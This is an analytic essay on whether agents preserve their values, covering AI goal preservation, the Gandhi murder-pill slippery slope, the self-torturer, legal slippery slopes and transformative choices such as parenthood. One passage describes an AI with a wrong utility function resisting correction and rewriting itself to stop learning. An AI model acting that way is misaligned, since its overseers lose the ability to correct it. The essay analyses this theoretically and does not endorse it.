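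Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Alice doesn't help, because she foresees that once she has, the AI will gain nothing by giving it to her. If the AI could visibly rewrite itself so that it hated breaking promises, she would help, and the AI would do better by its old goal. Or suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100, and get nothing if they fail. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has rewritten itself in the same way.

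A reader of erratio's post suggests a neater trade. Alex paints well but cares only about how much good music exists, while Beth composes well but cares only about paintings. Both would gain by swapping values. If they trusted each other, they could instead keep their values and agree that Alex will paint and Beth will compose.

Miller and colleagues expect an AI without serious rivals to leave its goals alone. An AI among rivals of similar strength would probably make some changes, and under fierce competition it might give up almost all its original goals. A more intelligent AI would also understand better which changes would help it, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence. They take this to refute a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Their argument undermines the prediction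 that an AI will normally keep its goals, but it does less damage to the reasoning behind goal preservation, because the AI still tests each change by its current goals.

They also describe a sequence of changes that ends in disaster for the original goal. An AI that values only paperclips forms an alliance with one that values only thumbtacks, and to build trust each adopts a goal that gives paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. Then they unexpectedly meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. A war would leave 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. Under their shared goal, war scores 50 and giving in scores 100, so they give in. The first AI has approved both changes and now wants to get rid of paperclips.

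Miller and colleagues suggest that, at the first change, the AI should also have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. With that restriction, it would have chosen war and the 50 paperclips. But the restriction may make an ally less willing to trust it, since the old goal would still partly constrain the new one. The disaster also depends on the AI not foreseeing that it would meet the third one. If it had, it might have refused the alliance or insisted on the restriction from the start.

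Häggström had already examined four challenges to the theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019): self-referential goals, Max Tegmark's argument from physics, moral realism, and the messiness of human motivation. A self-referential goal can undermine the intelligence that pursues it. Miller and colleagues mention Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to be stupid.

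A goal can also fail because it rests on a false assumption about the world. An AI might want as many souls as possible to reach heaven, and then discover that there is no heaven. Miller and colleagues count this "ontological crisis" as another way an AI might abandon its original goal. Judging by the current utility function seems unlikely to help here. If no action sends any souls to heaven, every action scores the same under the old goal, including adopting any new goal.

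*A short critique of Omohundro's Basic AI Drives* reports Häggström's suggestion that objective moral truths could override an AI's harmful goals. This would require that such truths exist (moral realism) and that recognizing them is enough to motivate an agent (internalism). Bostrom had anticipated a similar idea. He says a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to fully understand the moral truth, even if such understanding would move any agent to act on it.

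### Does rationality forbid the pill?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals. An agent that gives up a goal is normally less likely to achieve it, but it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. They conclude that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

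This is convincing when a goal lapses. If someone loses interest in running a marathon and stops training, we don't call her irrational for skipping a run. It is less convincing when someone takes a pill that removes the goal. As Gandhi raises the pill to his mouth, he still wants nobody to be murdered, and he knows that putting it down would prevent ten murders. If rationality requires him to choose each action by the goals he has at the time, he should put it down. If it only forbids him to have a goal while neglecting the means to it, he can comply by swallowing the pill and losing the goal. The realistic agent in the formal model chooses in the first way because Everitt and colleagues defined it to do so. The objection therefore doesn't refute their theorem, but we can't assume that every rational agent chooses in that way.

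### People who want to change

Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift. One reason is that we don't know exactly what our values are and want to be able to correct our beliefs about them. Someone who spends years pursuing fame may discover that she wanted the respect of a few people she admires. She has learned something about her values, which may not have changed.

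But people sometimes choose to change their values. Bostrom gives the example of having a child. People may expect to love the child for its own sake even if they don't much like children now, and he suggests they may already want to become someone who cares in this way. Similarly, one of Giang's present values is a wish to be slightly more frivolous. Goal preservation is therefore compatible with a change in values, as long as the person already wants the change and it goes no further than he wants.

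Judging a change by one's present values works less well for people whose values conflict. A reader of erratio's post describes Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic", in which a man opposed to killing wants to kill the robber who shot his girlfriend. He pays to have his outlook temporarily altered so that other people will seem to him to be just meat, but by the time he confronts the robber, he no longer cares about revenge. When he chose the alteration, it served his wish for revenge but, like the murder pill, would remove his objection to killing. Telling him to judge by his present values would not have helped, because those two values supported opposite choices.

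erratio's post sets Gandhi beside Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless. Charlie would refuse a pill that permanently cured his depression, because he thinks it would leave him with the delusion that everything is fine. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, but most people think he should take the pill. One commenter replies that he might agree to take it if he also cares about his family, whom his depression harms. That would be a reason by his own present values. If he really cares about nothing else, though, goal preservation supports his refusal. Anyone who still thinks he should take the pill has to appeal to something outside his present values, such as the claim that life isn't meaningless or that depression has damaged his ability to judge.

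### Guarding values and having reason to

Suppose someone offers a contented killer a pill that would make him a pacifist. He expects to commit ten murders if he refuses and none if he accepts, and by his present values ten is better. So he refuses, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the murder pill. If Gandhi were right to refuse simply because he was protecting the values he already had, the killer would be right too, which hardly anyone believes. Most of us admire Gandhi's refusal because he doesn't want to kill anyone.

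The prediction that agents who judge by their present values will usually guard them doesn't support the claim that they ought to. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* allows that someone who believes an act is wrong might have a reason not to become a person who would do it. But that is a moral reason, and Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are supposed to work for agents with almost any goal, including agents with no interest in morality.

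Guarding its values well can even be a serious fault in an agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they intend the agent to learn better values by updating its original function, it will want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. A person who protected his values this way would decide at twenty to stop listening to any argument that might change his mind.

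People can avoid this by caring more about acting well, whatever that turns out to involve, than about their present opinions on the subject. If an argument convinces someone like this that she should stop eating meat, the change serves what she already cared about. The murder pill wouldn't serve what Gandhi already cared about, because it would make him want to kill without giving him any reason to think he had been wrong.

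## One small pill at a time: steps each self accepts towards an end the first rejects

Gandhi refuses the murder pill because he judges the killer he would become by the values he has now. This protects him much less if the change comes in small doses. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still a pacifist by any ordinary standard, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi accepts. He then gets the same offer repeatedly.

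Alexander supposes that the first Gandhi might settle on five pills, because 95% may be the lowest level at which he can be sure of living by his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the old reluctance, and to him 90% doesn't sound so bad. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5% more murderous than himself, the 95% Gandhi will go on to 90%, the 90% Gandhi to 85%, and the last will rampage through Delhi. Giang slid into frivolity in the same way. Goal preservation doesn't prevent this, since each Gandhi judges the next pill by his present values and accepts it.

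Refusing the first pill would prevent the slide, but Alexander finds that odd too, because Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a barely noticeable change in himself. He suggests building a fence at a *Schelling point*, an arbitrary point that people treat as a dividing line because it stands out. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The
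 commitment has to be binding because a later Gandhi would prefer to put the fence at 90% pacifism.

Alexander also describes playing a computer game when he has work the next day. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 they still do. But if he sees the choice as stopping at midnight or playing until dawn, he will turn off the computer. Midnight makes a better fence than 12:10 because it is conspicuous. A player who has broken his midnight rule also has little reason to think he would keep a 12:10 one.

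### Where the series stops

Some series of this kind stop without a fence. The following model, invented purely for illustration, shows how. Suppose that a Gandhi who has taken k pills scores the prospect of ending at n pills as

n − (100 − k)n²/(2C).

The first term is the money, in millions of dollars. The second is his horror at what he would become. It grows with the square of n, so each additional pill is worse than the one before, but it shrinks as his remaining reluctance, 100 − k, falls. The larger the constant C, the less the horror counts against the money. Each Gandhi considers only the next pill, and takes it if he prefers that to stopping.

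After k pills, one more changes his score by 1 − (100 − k)(2k + 1)/(2C), so he takes it whenever (100 − k)(2k + 1) is less than 2C. That product peaks at 5,050 after 50 pills.

If C is 2,000, the limit is 4,000. After 26 pills the product is 74 × 53 = 3,922, so Gandhi takes another. After 27 it is 73 × 55 = 4,015, and he stops. The first Gandhi would have preferred to stop at 20, but he has little to complain about, since he scores 20 pills at 10 and 27 pills at 8.8. But if somebody tricked him into taking 73 pills, he would willingly take the other 27.

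If C is 2,600, the limit is 5,200, which the product never reaches, so the series runs to 100 pills. The first Gandhi's ideal is 26 pills, which he scores at +13, while he scores taking all 100 at −92.3. The last Gandhi has no reluctance left and counts only the money, so he scores taking all 100 at +100. Along the way, the ideal number rises and stays above the number already taken. It is 35 after 26 pills, 52 after 50, and 100 after 74.

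The outcome changes abruptly with C. The series stops at 50 if C is 2,525 and runs to 100 if C is 2,526. A Gandhi with either value would at first want to stop at 25, and he couldn't easily tell which value he had. Anyone who trusts the steps to stop by themselves is relying on a fact about their own values that they probably can't check.

Suppose that the first Gandhi, with C at 2,600, foresees that taking one pill will lead to taking all 100, and that he cannot bind himself to stop sooner. He can then choose only between no pills, which he scores at 0, and 100 pills, which he scores at −92.3. So he refuses the first pill, even though it would do almost no harm by itself and he would have liked to take 26.

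### Preferences that run in a circle

Gandhi slides because his values change, but the man in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) slides even though his preferences stay the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the case, he wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can try all the settings, but then he must return to his own and decide whether to move up by one for $10,000. He can never permanently move down. He feels no difference between adjacent settings, so he always prefers to take the money. But at the top he would be in agony, and he would rather be back at 0 without the $10 million. His preferences form a loop because he prefers each setting to the one below it, but the lowest to the highest.

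Each Gandhi ranks the outcomes consistently, but the rankings change from one Gandhi to the next. The self-torturer has inconsistent preferences that stay the same throughout. He therefore regrets the result by his original standard, and his first and last selves agree that something went wrong, whereas the first and last Gandhis cannot agree on this.

Arntzenius and McCarthy argue in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) that Quinn's reasoning contains a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman summarize the objection this way in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose the self-torturer tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. He will describe the top and bottom settings differently, so how often he uses a given description must change somewhere between two adjacent settings. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and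 the next one 96%. This is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, even if he can't feel the difference on any one occasion. He should weigh that extra pain against the money at every step, and at some point the money will no longer be worth it.

*The Self-Torturer*, a chapter in *Paradox Lost*, offers a similar solution, that an undetectable harm can outweigh a detectable benefit. Arithmetic supports this if the harms of the steps can be added up. If it would be worth giving up $10 million to avoid the pain of all 1,000 steps, it would be worth giving up $10,000, on average, to avoid the pain of one.

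Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this gives the wrong answer when someone faces only one step. In their example, researchers offer Barry, who has back pain, $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain undetectably worse. Surely he may accept. But if a self-torturer in the same pain ought to refuse the next step for the same money, then so should Barry. They also describe a smoker who runs the same tiny risk with every cigarette. If the pleasure is worth the risk once, it is worth it every time, so the standard theory seems to allow her to smoke always or never, but not to smoke a few cigarettes and quit.

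Their own solution starts from ordinary projects such as writing a book. No particular hour of writing is necessary, but someone who never writes won't have a book. The project requires the writer to work on it often enough, and permits her to write on a given afternoon even if she would rather read the newspaper. In the same way, the self-torturer's project of living a life relatively free of pain requires him to stop somewhere acceptable, and permits him to turn down the money even though he would prefer to take it. On this account, a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is irrational.

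A defender of the stepwise standpoint therefore can't show that a series was reasonable by showing that every step was. But Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution relies on a project that lasts. The self-torturer wants to avoid agony throughout, whereas the pills gradually end Gandhi's project of staying peaceful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets such cases aside, noting that someone left with no lasting concerns after a transformation may be bound to choose inconsistently over time.

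Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier stages, blames his pain on an accident and expects no further offers. He seems rational at every step, although he too ends in agony. A society may resemble him more than it resembles Quinn's original, because few of its members remember life five generations ago and they can't foresee everything their successors will be asked to accept.

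### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Someone can approach a series of choices in three ways. A *naive* chooser makes the plan he likes best and assumes he will follow it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what his later selves will do and picks his best option given those predictions. A *resolute* chooser, as in the theory Pettigrew criticizes, sticks to his original plan. With C at 2,600, the three get very different results from the pills.

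| How the Gandhis choose | Pills taken | Score by the first Gandhi | Score by the Gandhi who results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are naive | 100 | −92.3 | +100 |
| The first is sophisticated, and the others would look only one pill ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All are sophisticated | 44 | +6.8 | +23.2 |
| All stick to the first one's plan | 26 | +13 | +16.4 |

The naive Gandhi takes the first pill intending to stop at 26. When he gets there, he makes a new plan to stop at 35, then another to stop at 40, and so on to 100.

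The third row comes from reasoning backwards from the end. A Gandhi who has taken 70 pills or more would rather go on to 100 than stop. The one who has taken 69 would like just one more, but he knows that the Gandhi at 70 would go on to 100. He prefers 69 to 100, so he stops. The Gandhis from 60 to 68 can therefore safely carry on to 69, and they do. The one at 59 would rather stay where he is than end at 69, so he stops too. The same reasoning produces further stopping points at 53, 49 and 44, and everyone below 44 is willing to continue to 44. The first Gandhi can therefore take the first pill after all, provided that all his successors will reason this carefully and he can count on it. But the Gandhi at 44 prefers stopping there to ending at 49 by less than a hundredth of a point, so a slight misjudgment would lead him to continue.

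The first Gandhi does best if he is resolute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that it can be rational to stick to a plan against one's present preferences. Bratman argues that a self-torturer who planned to stop at setting 25 may reasonably expect that, if he goes further, he will continue to the top setting and regret it, so he should keep to his plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person need not continue to the top. He could stop at 26, with more money and no noticeable difference in pain, and it is hard to see what would be irrational about that.

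Bratman's argument has a different problem in Gandhi's case. The last Gandhi regrets nothing, so the wish to avoid regret gives Gandhi no reason to stop at the fence. Gauthier and McClennen recommend the way of deciding that best serves a person's concerns, even if it sometimes requires an act that doesn't serve them. But Gandhi's concerns change as he takes the pills. A rule of stopping at 26 best serves the first Gandhi, while a rule of stopping at 35 best serves the Gandhi who has already taken 26.

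In the model, the man who reaches a fence at 26 gives stopping there a score of 16.4, going on to 35 a score of 17.6 and going on to 100 a score of −42.3. He will stay behind the fence if he thinks crossing it means going all the way to 100, but he will cross if he thinks he could build another at 35. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested treating a single step as a symbol of all the steps that might follow, which could deter the man even if he knew he could stop later.

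An outside penalty doesn't depend on what Gandhi believes about his willpower. Crossing the fence can gain him at most 1.2 points, so a friend holding possessions he values at $2 million would be enough to deter him. But he has to go on valuing them, and his friend has to be willing to destroy them. If the later Gandhi is still of sound mind and asks for his things back, the friend is in much the same position as the Russian nobleman's wife.

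### When one law leads to another

In a society, the people who decide on the next step may not be the ones who took the previous one. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2002), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh says a person faces a slippery slope if decision A, which she may find appealing, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which she opposes. Volokh thinks such slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics, and each liked policies less the further they were from a single favourite. In that world, if B is unpopular today, it will still be unpopular after A.

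But laws can change what people want. A ban on smoking in public places may strengthen the feeling that it is wrong to smoke there, even if the authorities rarely punish anyone. An *attitude-altering* slippery slope occurs when a law also changes people's politics, so that they accept proposals they would have rejected before. For example, once the government registers guns, voters may start to see owning one as a privilege the government grants and can take away, and they might then support confiscation. Registration would then act much like one of Gandhi's pills.

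Volokh lists other ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation. People may think the change too small to be worth opposing. Passing it may give gun-control supporters political momentum. It may put some people off buying guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Registration also tells the government which houses to search, and it may supply the legal grounds for searching them. Volokh finds only the last two fairly plausible in this example, and neither requires anybody's values to change.

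Alexander's example of religious minorities also involves no change of values. Atheists who hate religion make up 49% of a country, and 51 small religions have 1% each. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists and let the government ban them, then do the same with the Sikhs and the Jains. If the banned groups lose their political voice, only 48% of the country is left to oppose the atheists' 49%, and the Zoroastrians can no longer protect themselves. Someone who looked only at the resulting laws might think the country had gradually come to despise religion.

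People may block a change they consider beneficial because they fear what it might lead to, just as the first Gandhi refuses a harmless pill. Volokh calls this the *slippery slope inefficiency*. One remedy is a constitutional right, which can act as a fence. People who trust the courts to protect gun ownership, abortion or free speech can vote for small restrictions with less fear of a total ban. In the privacy example, a secure rule against recording inside the home would have let the first generation accept cameras in the streets, but it would also have bound grandchildren who might have wanted the medical benefits of home recording.

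Tradition can also turn an exception into a fence. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years and that people there seem content with the ban.

### The case for letting each self decide

A barrier against future change favours the self who sets it up, and sometimes that self knows the least. Consider Daniel, who grows up in a sect that forbids novels, music and friendship with outsiders. At 18 he takes a job in town because his family needs the money. His workmates are kinder than the elders had led him to expect, and after a year he accepts an invitation to dinner. Later he borrows a novel. By 40 he has married one of his workmates and plays the fiddle at weddings, and his 18-year-old self would have thought him damned.

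Daniel knew more at each stage than he had at the one before. When he condemned the life he would lead at 40, he had never heard a fiddle or had a friend outside the sect. He was better placed to decide whether to go to dinner with people he had worked beside for a year. A promise to his father at 18 to leave town if he ever missed prayers would have let his most ignorant self control all the others.

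The stepwise standpoint also lets each Daniel run his own life, without having to live by values he has outgrown or doesn't yet hold. He also doesn't have to approve the whole transformation in advance, which would be a lot to ask.

Daniel could also have gone home at any time in the early years. A person who can turn back can treat each step as an experiment, but the self-torturer can't permanently lower the setting, and nobody offers Gandhi a pill that restores his pacifism. Some steps also make the next one harder to refuse. Alexander notes that if people let the government monitor all their communications, they can't secretly organize against a military coup. If they later put up with the new regime, that won't mean they endorsed it.

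### When the first self is right to object

The first Gandhi and the young Daniel both abhor where they end up, but Daniel changed because he found things out. Someone could have told him most of them at 18, although he might not have believed them. Gandhi learns very little from the pills. He finds out what it is like to be less reluctant to kill, but the first Gandhi already expected the killer to be perfectly happy and objected anyway. He also learns little from each later Gandhi's approval, since the pills helped to produce it.

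We can test a first self's objection by imagining that we tell him everything the later selves know. If he withdraws it, he was objecting out of ignorance. In the model, the first Gandhi already knows every score and still puts the end at −92.3.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed. Daniel's parents may grieve over his marriage, but the life he changed was mainly his own. Gandhi's changes lead him to kill other people, who never accepted any of the pills. The claim that each self should decide for himself can justify a lot of change in how someone lives, but it can't justify murder, however gradually he came to accept it.

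Even so, a terrible end doesn't make every step towards it a mistake. If there is a reliable fence at 26 pills, the first Gandhi has no reason to regret taking any of them. Without a fence, the first pill may be a mistake, although it would have been fine as a one-off offer, like Barry's injection. Volokh breaks this kind of decision into how much someone likes A, how much she dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead others to B.

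In the model, taking only the first pill is worth 0.98 to the first Gandhi, while the full slide is worth −92.3. If those are the only two possible results, he should refuse the pill when the chance of the slide is above about 1%. Stopping at 26 is worth 13, so he can accept a plan to stop there with up to about a 12% chance that the fence fails and he goes all the way.

In the reverse series, somebody pays the contented killer $1 million for each pill that makes him 1% less keen on killing, and he dreads becoming a pacifist as much as Gandhi dreads becoming a murderer. With the same formula and C at 2,600, he too would like to stop at 26 pills but goes on to take all 100, an end he scores at −92.3 when he starts. Telling him everything his later selves know might not change his mind, because he already knows that the pacifist will be content and that many lives will be saved, and he doesn't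 care about the people saved.

The information test therefore identifies an ignorant first self, but not a well-informed, cruel one. To judge Gandhi's objection sound and the killer's narrow, we have to count the lives of the people they would kill, which the killer doesn't value. Gandhi's fence would also work equally well for the killer, who could swear an oath at the 26th pill and stay mostly a killer, though everyone else would have reason to hope he broke it.

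## Becoming a parent or a vampire: weighing present and future values

Gandhi knows exactly what the murder pills will do to him, but people deciding whether to have a child know much less about the change ahead of them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that they can't find out in advance. She compares them to someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends have all become vampires already. The friends say that it is wonderful, but that a human can't possibly understand what it is like.

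The bite would be *epistemically transformative*, meaning that it would teach her something she can learn only by going through it, as tasting a durian for the first time does. It would also be *personally transformative*, because it would change what she cares about most. Paul thinks that having a first child is typically transformative in both ways. People can't know beforehand what it will be like to love this particular child, and afterwards they may care more about the child than about anything that mattered to them before.

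Both features make it hard to follow the usual advice, which is to estimate how good and how likely each outcome is, and then choose the best prospect. She can't estimate how good it would be to be a vampire. Even if she could, her estimate as a human would differ from her estimate as a vampire, and she would have to decide which to use. Her friends can tell her how satisfied they are, but this helps less than it seems to, because the bite changed what satisfies them. Paul also thinks that someone who decided whether to become a parent by relying on surveys of other parents, against her own sense of how she wants to live, would not be choosing authentically.

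Paul's own answer is that a woman deciding whether to have a child can ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would enjoy it. If she does want to, she has a reason to have a child that doesn't depend on predicting how it will turn out, and if not, she has a reason to keep the life she has.

The wish to discover belongs to the present self, so on Paul's view that self still decides, although the question is different. Discovery can't be the only thing that counts, since Gandhi would discover something by taking the murder pill. Paul sets such cases aside because she is concerned with choices that morality leaves open. But a woman who is curious about parenthood and also loves her present life still has to decide how much of that life she would give up for the discovery.

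### A decision for several selves

Pettigrew had struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child when he wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves*. In his version of the choice, someone has close friends, helps run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and prefers this life to a parent's, but expects that he would prefer being a parent if he adopted.

A childless man deciding whether to become a father could ask whether he would rather have his present preferences or the ones he would have as a father. Pettigrew objects that this second-order preference will often change along with the preferences it is about. The man would now rather be someone who puts his friends first, but once he is a father he would rather be someone who puts his child first. Voorhoeve uses the same fact to argue against measuring people's welfare by how well their preferences are satisfied. David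 Strohmaier (2021), reviewing Pettigrew's book, thinks second-order preferences deserve more than the three pages they get, especially as Pettigrew returns to them in a later chapter.

Pettigrew instead relies on his weighted average. The value of an option *a* is

V(a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P<sub>a</sub>(s) × Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>s,i</sub> U<sub>s,i</sub>

Each *s* is a way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop. P<sub>a</sub>(s) is the probability the present self gives *s* if she chooses *a*. U<sub>s,i</sub> is how much her self at time *i* values *s*, and α<sub>s,i</sub> is the weight given to that self. The weights in each *s* add up to 1.

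The formula averages the selves' values but uses only the present self's beliefs. Pettigrew's reason is that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the present self relies on her best evidence. Their values have no such common aim, so the others could complain if she considered only her own values.

Suppose that staying childless is worth 10 to a woman now, and to any later self who stays childless. Parenthood is worth 2 to her now and 12 to the parent she would become. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w, staying childless scores 10 and parenthood scores

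2w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 10w.

Parenthood scores higher than childlessness only if w is below 0.2. With equal weights it scores 7, so she should stay childless, even though she would be happier with her life as a parent than she would be without children.

Pettigrew can also use the formula to handle her ignorance about how she will change. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that her values would change as described, and a 30% chance that they would stay the same, so that as a parent she would still score parenthood at 2. Parenthood then scores 9 − 7w, which is less than 10 whatever the weights. Even if she ignored her present values completely, the chance of the change would have to be above 80% for parenthood to score more than 10. Paul would reply that she has no good way to estimate that chance for herself.

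### Comparing one self's scores with another's

These results assume that a point means the same to the woman and to the parent. If we double the parent's scale, parenthood is worth 24 to the parent instead of 12. It then scores 24 − 22w and wins if w is below about 0.64. A woman who gives her two selves equal weight would now have the child. So before she can choose, she needs to know how the parent's scale compares with her own.

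Pettigrew measures how much a self values an outcome by the risks she would take for it. If she is indifferent between getting the outcome for sure and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best possible outcome and an 80% chance of the worst, the outcome's value to her is a fifth of the way from the worst to the best. But this method doesn't establish whether the difference in value between the worst and the best is as great for one self as for the other.

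One remedy is to stipulate that everybody's worst outcome scores 0 and best outcome scores 1. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps dreaming up more horrifying tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and scores 0, which raises the scores of other outcomes, including eating a lemon ice cream. But Michael doesn't value ice cream more just because he has thought of a worse torture.

It may be hard to find something that both selves value equally. Pettigrew tries to do so with Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would make her value conformity even more. Her taste in ice cream would presumably stay the same. But if she values eating chocolate ice cream as part of a whole life, and as a police officer she comes to think better of that life, she will value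 eating chocolate ice cream more too. The difference in value between having chocolate and having vanilla may still stay the same.

That difference sets the size of a point but not where zero is. Knowing the size would be enough in most group decisions, because adding 5 points to all of one person's scores raises every option equally. But the parent exists only if the woman has a child, so adding 5 to the parent's scores raises only the option of having a child. Parenthood is then worth 17 to the parent, and it wins if w is below about 0.47 instead of 0.2.

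Pettigrew himself proposes matching intervals. A mother might remember how much she used to prefer being childless, and judge that parenthood has since risen in her estimation by 1.25 times that amount. The old gap was 8 points, so parenthood has risen by 10, from 2 to 12. A similar judgment about another outcome would fix the rest of her scale. This seems a sensible way to compare two selves, but she can make the comparison only after she has chosen. Before then, she has to guess what she will say as a mother or rely on what other mothers say, which brings back Paul's objection.

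### Choosing the weights

On Pettigrew's figures, Aneri should join the police as long as her present self gets less than five-sevenths of the weight. The theory doesn't require that it get less, because rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, as Burri (2022) explains in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*. But Pettigrew thinks some choices of weights are more reasonable than others, and he gives two main considerations.

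One reason to give some selves more weight than others is Parfit's psychological connectedness. Selves who share more of the present self's memories and values should receive more weight, partly so that people don't abandon their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. The other reason is gratitude to earlier selves, if the present self justly benefits from their sacrifices. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. She receives offers from a band and a university on the same day. If the younger Blandine gave up holidays to save the money that would now pay for the degree, the older one may owe her something.

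Weighting by connectedness gives the present self the most weight, and later selves less the more they have changed, so the vampire would count for less than the parent. It doesn't stop a slide like Giang's, though, because the weights shift as he changes. Suppose whichever Giang is deciding has a weight of 0.6, his nearest later self 0.3 and the remaining self 0.1. Using the distances from each self's ideal given earlier, where lower is better, the serious Giang scores staying as he is at 2, stopping at balanced at 1.4 and going on to frivolous at 2.9, so he plans to stop at balanced. Once he gets there, the balanced Giang has the largest weight. He scores staying at 1.9 and going on at 1.6, so he goes on.

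The philosopher Arif Ahmed has objected that a person who discounts her future by connectedness can be easy to exploit. Suppose a woman gives her present self a weight of 1, next year's self 0.5 and the following year's self 0.45. She has booked a holiday worth 10 for next year, and could swap it for one worth 12 the year after. Today the earlier holiday is worth 5 to her and the later one 5.4, so she pays a small fee to swap. A year later, the earlier holiday is worth 10 and the later one, now a year away, is worth 6, so she pays to swap back. She has then paid two fees for the holiday she had already booked.

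Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation doesn't make someone irrational. This is plausible if the woman's selves are like members of a group. Two friends who took turns to decide could lose money in the same way without either being irrational. Still, the woman pays both fees herself, and she could have avoided them by weighting her future differently.

Burri mainly criticizes what the weights leave out. In the published book, Fernando can sign up now for a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because he is most closely connected to his present self. Burri then introduces Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that she will later prefer to help charities. By the same reasoning, she should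 commit the money to portraits.

Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her retired self because that self has morally better values. Pettigrew's theory allows this, since he never claimed to list everything that should affect the weights. But then the average only reflects a moral judgment that has already decided the case. Burri accepts that the formula can still help people check their decisions, and she doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more guidance. Her two cases have the same structure as Gandhi and the contented killer.

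### Judging a life by the self who leads it

The weights would matter less if the present self had no special claim. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and who will drive a taxi in New York if he turns it down. He can't stand the idea of country life, but if he went he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies, and would be far more satisfied than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker thinks the prudent choice is to go, and that the taxi driver's low opinion of Wyoming doesn't count against it, because the taxi driver wouldn't be living there.

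Bricker compares how well each possible life satisfies the person who leads it, rather than asking only whether the resulting self prefers his own life. He imagines a pill that turns a man into the miserable slave of a wicked master and also makes him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that could have happened. The slave would rank his life above every alternative while still finding it wretched. By this measure, the slave's life scores below zero and the free man's above zero, so the prudent choice is to refuse the pill.

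Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, reaches a similar view from a case in which every choice leads to regret. If you marry, you will prefer being single, and if you stay single, you will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that you should judge each life by how you would feel about it while leading it, and ignore how you would feel about a life you never led. So you should marry if you would quite enjoy being married, despite wishing you were single, and would be miserable on your own.

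This rule can overrule a preference that both possible selves share. Suppose a man would prefer to be married whether he married or stayed single, but would love his life only if he stayed single. As a single man he would rate single life 8 and marriage 9, while as a married man he would rate marriage −1 and single life −5. Under Bykvist's rule, we compare 8 with −1, so he should stay single. Bykvist also warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is *better* for someone and desires determine what is *good* for him. This case shows why, because marriage would then be better for the man even though it would be bad for him and single life would be good.

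Pettigrew's formula is already consistent with part of Bykvist's lesson, since each later self scores only the life in which he exists. Pettigrew and Bykvist differ over how to treat the self who is deciding. Read literally, Bykvist's rule favours having the child, because the parent's 12 is higher than the childless woman's 10. The 2 that she gives parenthood beforehand doesn't count, as if w were zero.

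Bricker still counts the earlier selves but gives each year of life the same weight. If the woman is 30 and will live to 80, she holds her present values for 30 of her 80 years, so w is 0.375. Parenthood then scores 8.25, so by this weighting she should stay childless. If a vampire's life has the same scores but lasts 3,000 years, w is 0.01, and becoming one scores 11.9. Weighting every year equally therefore gives the human's values almost no influence when the later self lives that long.

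Bricker also recognizes that some wishes are meant to count only while the person still has them. Someone who orders dessert before a huge dinner wants it only if he will still want it when it comes. But suppose a writer spends his life on a masterpiece that he hopes will make him famous after his death, then stops caring about fame on his deathbed. Bricker counts the earlier wish, because the writer in his youth would not have wanted publication to depend on such a change of heart. The woman considering the bite could sort her own objections the same way. Her love of sunny mornings may be like the wish for dessert, while a conviction that it is wrong to feed on people would be more like the writer's wish for fame.

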